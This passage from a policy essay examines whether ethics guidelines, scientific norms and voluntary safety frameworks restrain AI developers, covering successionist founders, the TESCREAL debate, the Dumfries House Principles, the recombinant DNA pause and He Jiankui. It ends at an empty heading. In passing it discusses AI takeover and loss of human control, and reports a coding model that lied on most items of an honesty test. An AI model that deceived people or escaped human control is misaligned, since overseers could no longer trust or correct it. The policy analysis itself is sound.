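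Succession contradicts a permanent principle of human control, such as the Dumfries House Principles' requirement that humans always control AI, but it is compatible with a temporary one. A successionist might want firm human control over today's systems because they think these systems would make poor successors. Goertzel's version of succession would let people choose whether to take part, but a right to opt out is much weaker than control over what the AI does to the rest of the world.

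People can also expect succession without wanting it. Musk's 2014 post expressed fear of it, and in *The Merge* Altman presented humanity serving as a bootloader for digital intelligence as a fate that a merge might avert. Torres nevertheless concludes that humanity's elimination is Altman's "best-case scenario". That follows only if people who merge with machines are no longer human, which Torres believes and Altman apparently doesn't.

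### How a goal can weaken a rule

A singularity or transhumanist goal can raise the value a developer places on being first. With the previous section's illustrative figures, a developer that values winning at $1 trillion gains $100 billion from a breach that adds 0.1 to its chance of winning. If its founder thinks the first superintelligence will settle the future of all life, and so values winning at $100 trillion, the same breach is worth $10 trillion, more than any court could impose as a fine. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes Altman as calling the good case "just so unbelievably good" that describing it makes a person sound crazy.

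Still, a developer can want a singularity without wanting to be the one who causes it. Someone who thinks superintelligence will be good whoever builds it has little reason to beat a like-minded rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, that person has low enmity, which makes the race safer. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that projects may prefer their own AGI more strongly when they disagree about goals. A grand goal becomes dangerous when a developer also believes that only its own company can be trusted with it.

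Those who share Andreessen's view object to delay itself, so they would oppose a pause even if every rival paused too. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. But if a year of safety work lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save, on average, 8 million of the 8 billion people alive. The two effects are equal at a reduction of 0.075 points. Anyone who uses this argument against a pause must therefore believe that the pause would reduce the risk by less than that, or that the benefits of superintelligence would be much larger than preventing a tenth of deaths.

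A founder's goals can also make losing human control seem less bad. Suppose that a breach adds one percentage point to the risk of AI taking over, and that most people would put the loss at $10 trillion, so the expected loss is $100 billion. A founder who would regard half of the possible takeovers as acceptable successions counts only $50 billion. The founder might then break a rule that another developer, facing the same facts, would keep. H falls but doesn't reach zero, because an AI that killed everyone and then pursued something worthless would be a disaster even by a convinced successionist's standards.

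The remaining danger is that a developer may believe its mission already fulfils the rule. The leaders of a company that exists to benefit humanity through superintelligence can sincerely read a guideline that AI should benefit humanity as an endorsement. Of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey, 38 stated a humanitarian goal, but only 18 had dedicated efforts on AGI safety. Precise rules are harder to reinterpret in this way. A founder can respond to "keep humans in control" by saying that merging with AI is how humans will keep control, but "stop training if the model fails this test" requires the same action whatever the company's mission.

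All of these effects can occur in an ordinary company. But customers and shareholders can offset a founder's desire for a singularity in the commercial developer, while in the mission-driven lab one person's values for V and H become the lab's.

### The case that believers are more careful

Much of the early worry about AI catastrophe came from people who also hoped for a transhuman future. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom alongside Kurzweil among the transhumanist writers who predicted in the 1990s that AI would overtake human intelligence. Yudkowsky and Bostrom later became two of the best-known people warning that this could cause human extinction. In his 2015 posts, *Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, Altman treated the technology as "something we should be afraid of" and discussed what to do about it. Someone who thinks superintelligence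 is impossible has no reason to make sacrifices to keep it safe.

Belief in superintelligence thus raises H as well as V. Suppose that outside penalties and lost business come to $40 billion, the expected harm d·H to $70 billion, and the expected gain from a breach w·V to $100 billion. The developer keeps the rule, because 110 exceeds 100. Now suppose its leaders decide that both the benefits and the harms of superintelligence are twice as large. The expected harm rises to $140 billion and the expected gain to $200 billion, but penalties and lost business stay at $40 billion. The developer now breaks the rule, because 200 exceeds 180. If the expected harm had started at $110 billion, doubling the stakes would have given the developer more reason to keep the rule. Stronger belief widens the gap between expected gain and expected harm, whichever is larger, and makes ordinary penalties matter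 less.

The historical evidence for the hopeful version is mixed. Yudkowsky calls for an indefinite pause in AI research, backed by a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that break it. Altman and Musk helped to found OpenAI in the same year as Altman's posts. People who feared superintelligence but thought somebody would build it anyway came to see that fear as a reason to build it first and more carefully. Fear would lead them to support a common rule only if they trusted others to keep it.

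### The TESCREAL argument

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru deny that the hopeful and the fearful are really opposed. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, which favours settling space and creating many kinds of posthuman minds
- singularitarianism, the expectation that humans will soon create superhuman intelligence
- cosmism
- rationalism, a community founded by Yudkowsky that studies how to form true beliefs and make good decisions
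- effective altruism, which uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that seven ideologies drive the race to build AGI. The ideologies share members, funders and a history that Gebru and Torres trace through transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenics. Current and former billionaires who hold such views have put tens of billions of dollars into them. Believers expect AGI to bring either utopia or doom, so they want to build it both for its rewards and to make sure that careful people get there before careless ones. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these ideologies.

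The argument about whether guidelines can bind developers is strongest without the link to eugenics. If the people who write safety rules share the developers' belief that AGI must come, the rules will cover only how to build it, not whether to build it. Developers can then obey every rule and still build AGI, which is what critics consider most dangerous. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, adds that developers use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

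Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on anybody's motives. Engineers can test a system built for a specific application against that application. A system meant to do everything has no specific application to test against, so it "cannot be appropriately tested for safety", in the words of their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted. This is a difficulty for any rule that depends on tests. Evaluators such as the AI Security Institute can still measure particular dangers in a general model, such as hacking, but they can only look for dangers that somebody has thought of.

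Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, replies that the label groups people who want opposite things. Gebru and Torres apply it to both Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop, and Andreessen, who blames people who favour delay for deaths that AI could have prevented. Brennan grants that they share premises: that human minds aren't unique, the future will soon become very strange, AI will do much to determine it, and intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Republicans and Democrats also share premises, such as the value of elections and free speech, and nobody could predict a party's policy from them.

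Brennan also objects to inferring people's goals from their associations. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Torres often cites thought experiments in which a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would justify an extreme act. But philosophers discuss such cases to find flaws in their principles, and Brennan says Torres has found little evidence of anybody acting on them. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) suggests separating the general concept of AI safety from the specific conception that Gebru and Torres attack, so that critics can reject that conception without discarding the general concept.

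Brennan is more convincing about individuals. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as once saying that he would sacrifice "all of humanity" if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligent AIs, yet Yudkowsky is campaigning to stop the research. The TESCREAL label is therefore a poor guide to whether a given developer will follow a given rule. Gebru and Torres make a stronger case about the agenda, because insiders who share an expectation that AGI is coming propose a narrower range of rules, even when they disagree fiercely about which to adopt.

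### Money and competition as a rival explanation

Perhaps singularity and transhumanist goals hardly matter, and developers race because it is to their advantage. All the race models in the previous section can produce a dangerous race without a transhumanist developer. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, a rival's conduct predicted unsafe play, but willingness to take risks did not. If the same holds in the industry, replacing a founder who has these goals with an executive who doesn't would change little.

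The surveys fit this explanation in one respect. Fitzgerald and colleagues found some public engagement with safety in 11 of the 20 purely humanitarian projects and in 4 of the 11 purely intellectual ones. The difference is modest and the sample small. It may also reflect the type of institution, since most humanitarian projects belonged to companies and most intellectual ones to universities. Declared transhumanists had no large projects and lacked the money and staff to reach the frontier.

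Developers' stated goals may even be a product of commercial interest. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that uncertainty about AGI lets companies and investors present its development as an ethical duty. Promising to transform civilisation attracts more capital and talent than promising better office software. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* reads Altman's 2025 essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform. Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accusing Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be.

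Money explains the speed of the race to build AGI better than it explains why the race began. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, years before it had much to sell, so its founders needed some other reason to think AGI was worth pursuing. Now that frontier development costs tens of billions of dollars, every developer needs investors or a rich parent company, and their conduct converges. Singularity or transhumanist beliefs therefore probably matter most in deciding who enters the race and what a leader does when superintelligence seems close enough for money to stop mattering. Developers have already entered the race, but nobody has yet observed a leader at that later point, so past behaviour under commercial pressure is a poor guide to what one would do.

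OpenAI's leaders have recently put more stress on human control. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to AI's capabilities. In making the proposal, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

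Torres reads Altman's May statement as an attempt to calm people worried about layoffs. That may be right, but Altman may still have meant it, and staff and officials can quote a public promise back to him later. The November statement is more significant because it treats not building superintelligence as a real option. In *The Merge*, Altman had written that superhuman AI was going to happen unless humanity destroyed itself first. A leader who still believed that would expect that if one company stopped alone, another would build it instead.

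## Ethical guidelines and the norms of scientists

The worry that a rival would build superintelligence anyway would be much weaker if every developer shared a norm against some dangerous step and knew that the others shared it too. A norm needs no parliament or inspectors, but it has an effect only if somebody drafts a guideline, developers endorse it, managers turn it into a requirement, and an engineer or executive makes a different decision because of it.

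### Who writes the guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI. Companies had issued a little over a fifth of them, and government agencies about as many. AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us* notes that 88% of the documents appeared after 2016. Lundgren's *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023) lists the most common principles: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appeared in all 84, and documents that used the same word often differed on what it meant and whom it applied to. AI Myths suggests that companies would argue much harder over the definition of fairness if breaching it had serious legal consequences.

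Few of these documents dealt with superintelligence. One exception was the Asilomar AI Principles, which AI researchers adopted in January 2017 at a meeting in Asilomar, California, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. Each of the 23 principles had the support of at least 90% of those present. Under the principles, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, AI that improves itself should be strictly controlled, and superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, endorsed them, as did Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director. The race between their organisations continued, and it might have been worse without the principles, but there is no well-known case of any of the three delaying a model because of them.

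Governments have endorsed guidelines too. In 2019, 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens undue harm, though only "as appropriate". In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation that AI should not be used for mass surveillance and that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. The United States, home to most frontier developers, was not a member of UNESCO at the time. Both texts address governments first, so they reach a developer only if a government acts on them.

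### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles had a more direct link to the developers, who helped to write them. King Charles III hosted AI leaders at Dumfries House, his Scottish estate, on 17 September 2026. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) lists Hassabis and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among them. The Ditchley Foundation then ran confidential talks until the launch on 4 December.

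Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings. The first describes AI as an essential engine of human progress, and the second describes prudence at the frontier as "common sense". Under others, AI should serve people and the environment, power should be accountable, AI should be safe and honest by design, and its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. The last two concern work and education. Each principle comes with practical implications. For example, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most important decisions about health, justice, education or security, and children need special protection from manipulation. These protections would matter to a company selling AI to hospitals or schools, but they have little bearing on whether to start a dangerous training run.

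The principle on control is narrower than some reports suggest. Its heading requires human *accountability* where the stakes are ultimate, whereas the Associated Press (2026) summarised the principle as requiring that humans always control AI. A person can be accountable for a system they no longer control, so a successionist founder could accept blame for whatever an AI does and still hope that it escapes human direction.

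The Ditchley Foundation also says the principles can't settle AI's "ultimate form", or what it would mean for humans to stop being the only source of advanced intelligence. Transhumanist and successionist developers differ most from everyone else on these questions. Leaving them open probably made agreement easier, and it meant nobody had to give up a long-term goal to take part.

Taking part may not even amount to a promise. The principles have no list of signatories, according to *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026), and the foundation describes the companies' representatives as participants. No organisation checks compliance. Thesis9 nevertheless sees some value in the text, because campaigners and regulators can quote it to a company that later acts against it. This is plausible for the right to appeal to a human, which a company either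 provides or doesn't, but much less plausible for prudence at the frontier, since almost any developer can describe its own pace as prudent.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. It is too early to say whether the principles have changed any company's conduct.

### What drafting can remove

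A guideline can lose its strictest parts before anyone endorses it. In 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, helped draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. His list included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. By March 2019, no non-negotiable red lines remained, according to his slides for the European Parliament (Metzinger, 2019).

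AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that Pachl, a member of the group, said industry participants were keen to play down the risks. According to Pachl, the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, made sure the term "red lines" was removed from the text. The Digitaleurope head declined to comment. A section on long-term risks, including the possibility of extremely intelligent systems, was also removed. The account comes from people who lost the argument, but the final guidelines do lack the red lines.

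Metzinger called the result "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in an essay excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He also called it the best text in the world on the subject. In a speech to university leaders, reported by Times Higher Education, he made the wider charge of "ethics washing", which means holding ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. On this view, a guideline can be worse than nothing because it diverts attention that might have led to a law.

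### From a principle to an engineer's decision

Even a demanding guideline has no effect until somebody inside a company acts on it. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, affects developers' decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest learned that it was based on the association's code, and saw a short version of it. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, most adapted from real dilemmas that developers had described online.

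The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated on emissions tests. Twenty-one of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. With groups of that size, a standard test would reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points or more between the two sets of professionals. The comparison group had also received a general appeal to behave ethically, so the experiment measured what a written code adds to such an appeal. McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and others that found no effect.

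Knowing about a real case may have mattered more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 who would have. The difference suggests that engineers learn more from a concrete disaster than from a principle, although students who follow such news may care more about ethics to begin with.

An engineer who accepts ethical guidelines may still be unable to change the product. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, interviewed 25 AI ethics practitioners, many of them current or former members of technology companies' responsible AI teams, and identified three obstacles. Work was scheduled around product launches, which ethical concerns rarely delayed. Companies rewarded staff for measurable results, and ethics is hard to measure. Frequent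 reorganisations broke up the working relationships the practitioners relied on. With little support from senior managers, the practitioners had to persuade product teams one at a time.

Twenty-five interviews can't show how common these problems are, and people whose job is to raise objections may notice resistance more than success. But the interviews help explain why a code might fail even among engineers who agree with it. Delaying a launch costs money, and the managers who decide whether to delay are also responsible for meeting the launch date.

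These earlier findings concern ordinary software and consumer products. Neither study observed executives deciding whether to train or release a frontier model, a choice made by far fewer people with far more money at stake. More recent writing on the field is often commentary. For example, O'Hara (2026) describes AI ethics as "a growing cottage industry" in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*.

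### Are guidelines useless?

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, argues that ethical guidelines for AI are useless, for three reasons. Their principles are meaningless, because terms such as "fairness" can fit whatever a company has already decided to build. They are isolated, because the industry and the education system mostly ignore ethics. They are toothless, because companies face no consequences for breaking them. Google, for instance, announced an outside council in 2019 to review its projects against its AI principles, but gave it no power to stop a project. Munn adds that guidelines do harm by drawing money and people away from better methods, such as audits.

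Lundgren replies that Munn has picked out the bad examples. A guideline doesn't need a perfect definition of fairness if it requires a developer to choose one, test the system against it and publish the choice. Lundgren cites guidelines he co-wrote, which contain more than 70 such requirements. One requires developers to balance accuracy against explainability according to the setting, so that explainability counts for more in policing than in healthcare. Munn's preferred remedies, such as audits and consulting affected groups, already appear in many guidelines.

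Lundgren makes the stronger argument about meaning, because people can check whether a company published its choice but not whether it heeded a call for prudence. But he concedes that guidelines on their own are toothless, and answers that enforcement has to come from elsewhere. One of his examples is the CE mark, which manufacturers use to certify that their own products meet European standards. European law requires the mark on many products, however, and authorities can remove a falsely marked product from sale. The example therefore shows that self-certification can work when backed by law, but it doesn't support relying on a guideline without that backing.

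### How one red line became law

Lundgren also argues that guidelines prepare the ground for standards and laws. Citizen scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines, is a test of this claim. The final guidelines of April 2019 downgraded it from something Europe should never do to a "critical concern". Two months later, the same expert group recommended a ban on mass scoring in a separate paper. The Commission's white paper of February 2020 disappointed many members of the group, some of whom asked why it had mostly ignored their detailed proposals, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. But in April 2021 the Commission proposed a law prohibiting social scoring by public authorities. The final AI Act of 2024 extended the ban to companies, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

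The voluntary guidelines came before the binding law, which was stricter. That counts against the idea that ethics debates mainly served to delay regulation, at least in Europe, where the whole process took about five years. It is harder to show that the guidelines caused the ban, because the Commission's incoming president had promised AI legislation in July 2019, and China's social credit system had already alarmed many European politicians. The expert group most likely contributed a ready-made list and vocabulary for lawmakers, and the Act's preamble recalls the group's seven principles.

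The ban also placed little burden on the frontier developers, since none of them depended on selling social scores. Metzinger's red line on AI that people can't understand or control would have burdened them heavily, and it did not become a ban. One case can't prove a pattern, but this one fits the condition for compliance, which predicts that companies will lobby harder against a norm the more it would burden them. Five years is also a long time when open models trail the frontier by a few months.

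### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists have done better at least once. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared it might create bacteria that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique and had the most to gain from using it.

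As far as is known, scientists in open research observed the pause, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, where the AI researchers also met in 2017, and replaced the pause with safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. The pause meets the test of binding because ambitious scientists in a fast-moving field gave up months in which they might have made a discovery first, though no law required them to.

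In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, made its own version of the precautions a condition of its grants, so scientists who ignored them could lose their funding. Congress debated several bills to extend the rules to private companies but passed none.

The funding rules were soon tested. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the breach only months later. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval. He lost his department chairmanship and several research grants as a result.

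The norm did not hold in secret laboratories. In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme set out to engineer antibiotic-resistant bacteria, one of the things Berg and colleagues had asked everyone to put off. Its scientists didn't need to publish, and their state wanted the work that the norm forbade.

### He Jiankui

The norm against heritable embryo editing, which changes the genes of an embryo and all its descendants, failed publicly. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems had been solved and society broadly agreed. China's health ministry had already forbidden the practice in 2003, but its rules carried no specific criminal penalty. In 2017, the US National Academies said in a report that trials might one day be permissible under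 strict conditions, which an impatient scientist could read as encouragement.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen who had trained in the United States, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. That same week *The CRISPR Journal* published an article in which He and his colleagues set out five ethical principles. They endorsed editing only for serious disease, "never vanity", and called for respect for the child's autonomy. Critics pointed out that doctors already had safe ways to stop a father with HIV from infecting his child, so editing had exposed the girls to risk for little benefit. The journal retracted the article in February 2019 because He and his colleagues had not disclosed their own clinical work.

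He had joined the ethical debate and written a guideline that, in his own view, his project satisfied. This is the danger noted earlier with developers whose mission is to benefit humanity, and in his case it involved an actual experiment on children.

Several other scientists in America knew of He's plans or suspected them. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018 and objected in private. Nobody raised a public alarm. Each may have thought it was someone else's job, and no organisation was clearly responsible for receiving such a report.

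A Chinese court punished He Jiankui afterwards, sentencing him in December 2019 to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. China made implanting a gene-edited human embryo a specific crime from March 2021.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

Heritable editing remains widely prohibited. In a 2020 survey, Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that forbade it. It isn't a crime in the United States, but since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials, which in practice blocks the trials. In May 2025, three scientific and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium.

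Two companies, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, formed anyway to pursue embryo editing. In October 2025 a third, Preventive, announced that it had raised nearly $30 million. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the next month that Preventive's backers included Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. According to the newspaper, the company had looked at places where the law might allow the work, including the United Arab Emirates. Preventive says it will do laboratory research first and won't attempt a pregnancy unless it can show that the method is safe.

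If Preventive keeps to that, it will not have broken the safety part of the norm stated at the 2015 summit, though the summit also called for broad agreement in society. Altman's investment does not show how he would treat a guideline on AI, since a person can support both preventing inherited disease and caution about superintelligence. But the companies do show that a norm among scientists restrains research less once investors can pay for work that public funders refuse to support.

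### Why one norm held and the other failed

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | He Jiankui, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mostly public grants | Money that He raised himself, by the account of Chinese investigators |
| Control by peers | The leading researchers wrote the rule | Some peers knew, and none stopped him |
| Commercial stakes | Small but growing | He had biotechnology companies, but fame was the nearer prize |
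| Criminal law | None | A ministry ban with no specific criminal offence |
| The actor's aims | To protect the field and be able to continue | To be first with a historic medical advance |
| What the norm asked for | A few months' delay of named experiments | An open-ended wait |

Two cases that differ in so many ways can't show which difference decided the outcome. Criminal law is the least likely, because no criminal law backed the norm that held. Public funding surely helped keep the rules in force after 1976, but the pause began before the NIH attached any conditions.

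Aims and visibility probably mattered more. A molecular biologist in 1974 wanted recognition from the same colleagues who had asked for the delay, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach to them. In the condition for compliance, R was large compared with the value of a few months' head start. He Jiankui also sought recognition, but he expected to be admired for breaking the norm, much as the pioneers of in vitro fertilisation had outlasted their critics. If a developer expects a breach to improve its reputation in the end, R is negative, and the norm gives it a reason to commit the breach.

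Frontier AI has features of both cases. As in 1974, a small number of people lead the field, and most of them know each other. But private money funds the work, and the commercial stakes are much larger than in either case. Unlike a biologist, a developer can also benefit from work it keeps secret, because it can use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and build the next model.

### What norms can do without a penalty

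A norm can still change behaviour when developers want to hold back but doubt that their rivals will. In the assurance game described earlier, a public agreement that raised each developer's trust in its rival from 60% to 70% would cross the two-thirds threshold, and both would hold back instead of racing, even without a penalty. With six developers, where one defector undoes the benefit of the others' restraint, each would need about 92% confidence in each of its five rivals. A general statement that some of them helped to draft is unlikely to create that much confidence.

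A more useful norm could follow the 1974 letter, which named two kinds of experiment, so everyone could tell what a breach was. The letter called for a delay until a meeting to reconsider the matter, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the work for good. The people best able to do the experiments signed it. An equivalent for AI might name a type of training run and the date of a review. Developers would probably resist it more than they resisted the Dumfries House Principles, because they would have to give something up.

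A commercial developer has reasons to respect even a vague norm if doing so is easy. Its customers may ask about the norm, its lawyers may expect it to become law, and journalists can easily report that the company broke a public principle. For these reasons, the developer will probably provide an appeal to a human or publish its test results, but it is unlikely to give up its lead over competitors.

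Whether a norm binds a mission-driven lab depends almost entirely on whose opinion its founder values. A founder who wants the respect of other AI scientists could accept a pause, as biologists did in 1974, and might even be easier to persuade than a listed company, since no shareholder would object to the delay. A founder who expects later generations to vindicate the first person to build superintelligence is closer to He Jiankui, and may write ethical principles as sincerely as he did. Outsiders can't easily tell these two founders apart in advance. A norm could still constrain the second founder through the researchers the lab has to hire, if enough of them regard the forbidden work as something their profession doesn't do.

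## Promises and safety frameworks of the companies

A company's promise applies to a named company, whereas a professional norm leaves each scientist to decide whether it applies to them. The best promises also describe actions that outsiders can check. Since 2023, the frontier developers have made such promises to two American presidents, an international summit and the public, and some of these promises have since become harder to keep.

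### How a safety framework works

The companies' most detailed promises are in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents.

A framework has four steps. The company names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help people with modest expertise make a biological weapon. It tests new models for that capability. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must add safeguards, such as classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content) or stronger protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Then somebody at the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if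 it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

The company has discretion at every step, beginning with the threshold. Anthropic (2026) said it had defined its early safety levels in detail and intentionally left the later ones largely undefined. This was sensible, since nobody knew what models several generations away would be like. It also postponed the hardest promises until the company could see what it would have to give up to keep them.

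Companies also have to interpret their test results. Once Anthropic's models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appear before such studies end. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but another company could have decided that the same results allowed it to carry on.

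Even deciding whether to run a test can require judgement. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors companies' safety policies, asked Google about new evaluations. According to Gallagher, Google first answered that the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that it had run more. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

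In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as saying that it then required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

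In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.

In every dispute, the company that wanted to release the model also made the final decision about what its rule meant. Still, the Midas Project is a critic of these companies, and none of the companies' explanations is absurd. An honesty test, for example, may well be less informative about a coding tool than about a chatbot.

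Many of these procedures also apply just before a release. The mission-driven lab never releases anything, so a framework could bind it only if the thresholds covered training and internal use, which are the least visible to outsiders.

### What became of the 2023 promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies had kept them.

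They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original wording. For example, the commitment on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, became three indicators: whether the company did it internally, whether it used outsiders, and whether it covered all the listed risks. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator from what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

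The companies satisfied 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. xAI had not signed.

| Commitment | Average of 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
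| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Sharing information | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

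The best result is partly an artefact of the scoring, because companies that made no audio or image models received full scores for marking their output. The average among the eight that did make them was 84%. The paper gives two values for the worst result because Palantir, a data analysis company, has a score of zero in the text and a full score in the detailed results. Both values are lower than every other average.

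A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because Wang and colleagues gave no credit for anything a company had kept private. Companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The scoring was generous in other respects. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

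High scores are also weak evidence that the promises bind companies, because a company may have done what it promised for other reasons. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, which also helps them market the models. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to show whether the promise changed anything.

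### What became of the 2024 promises

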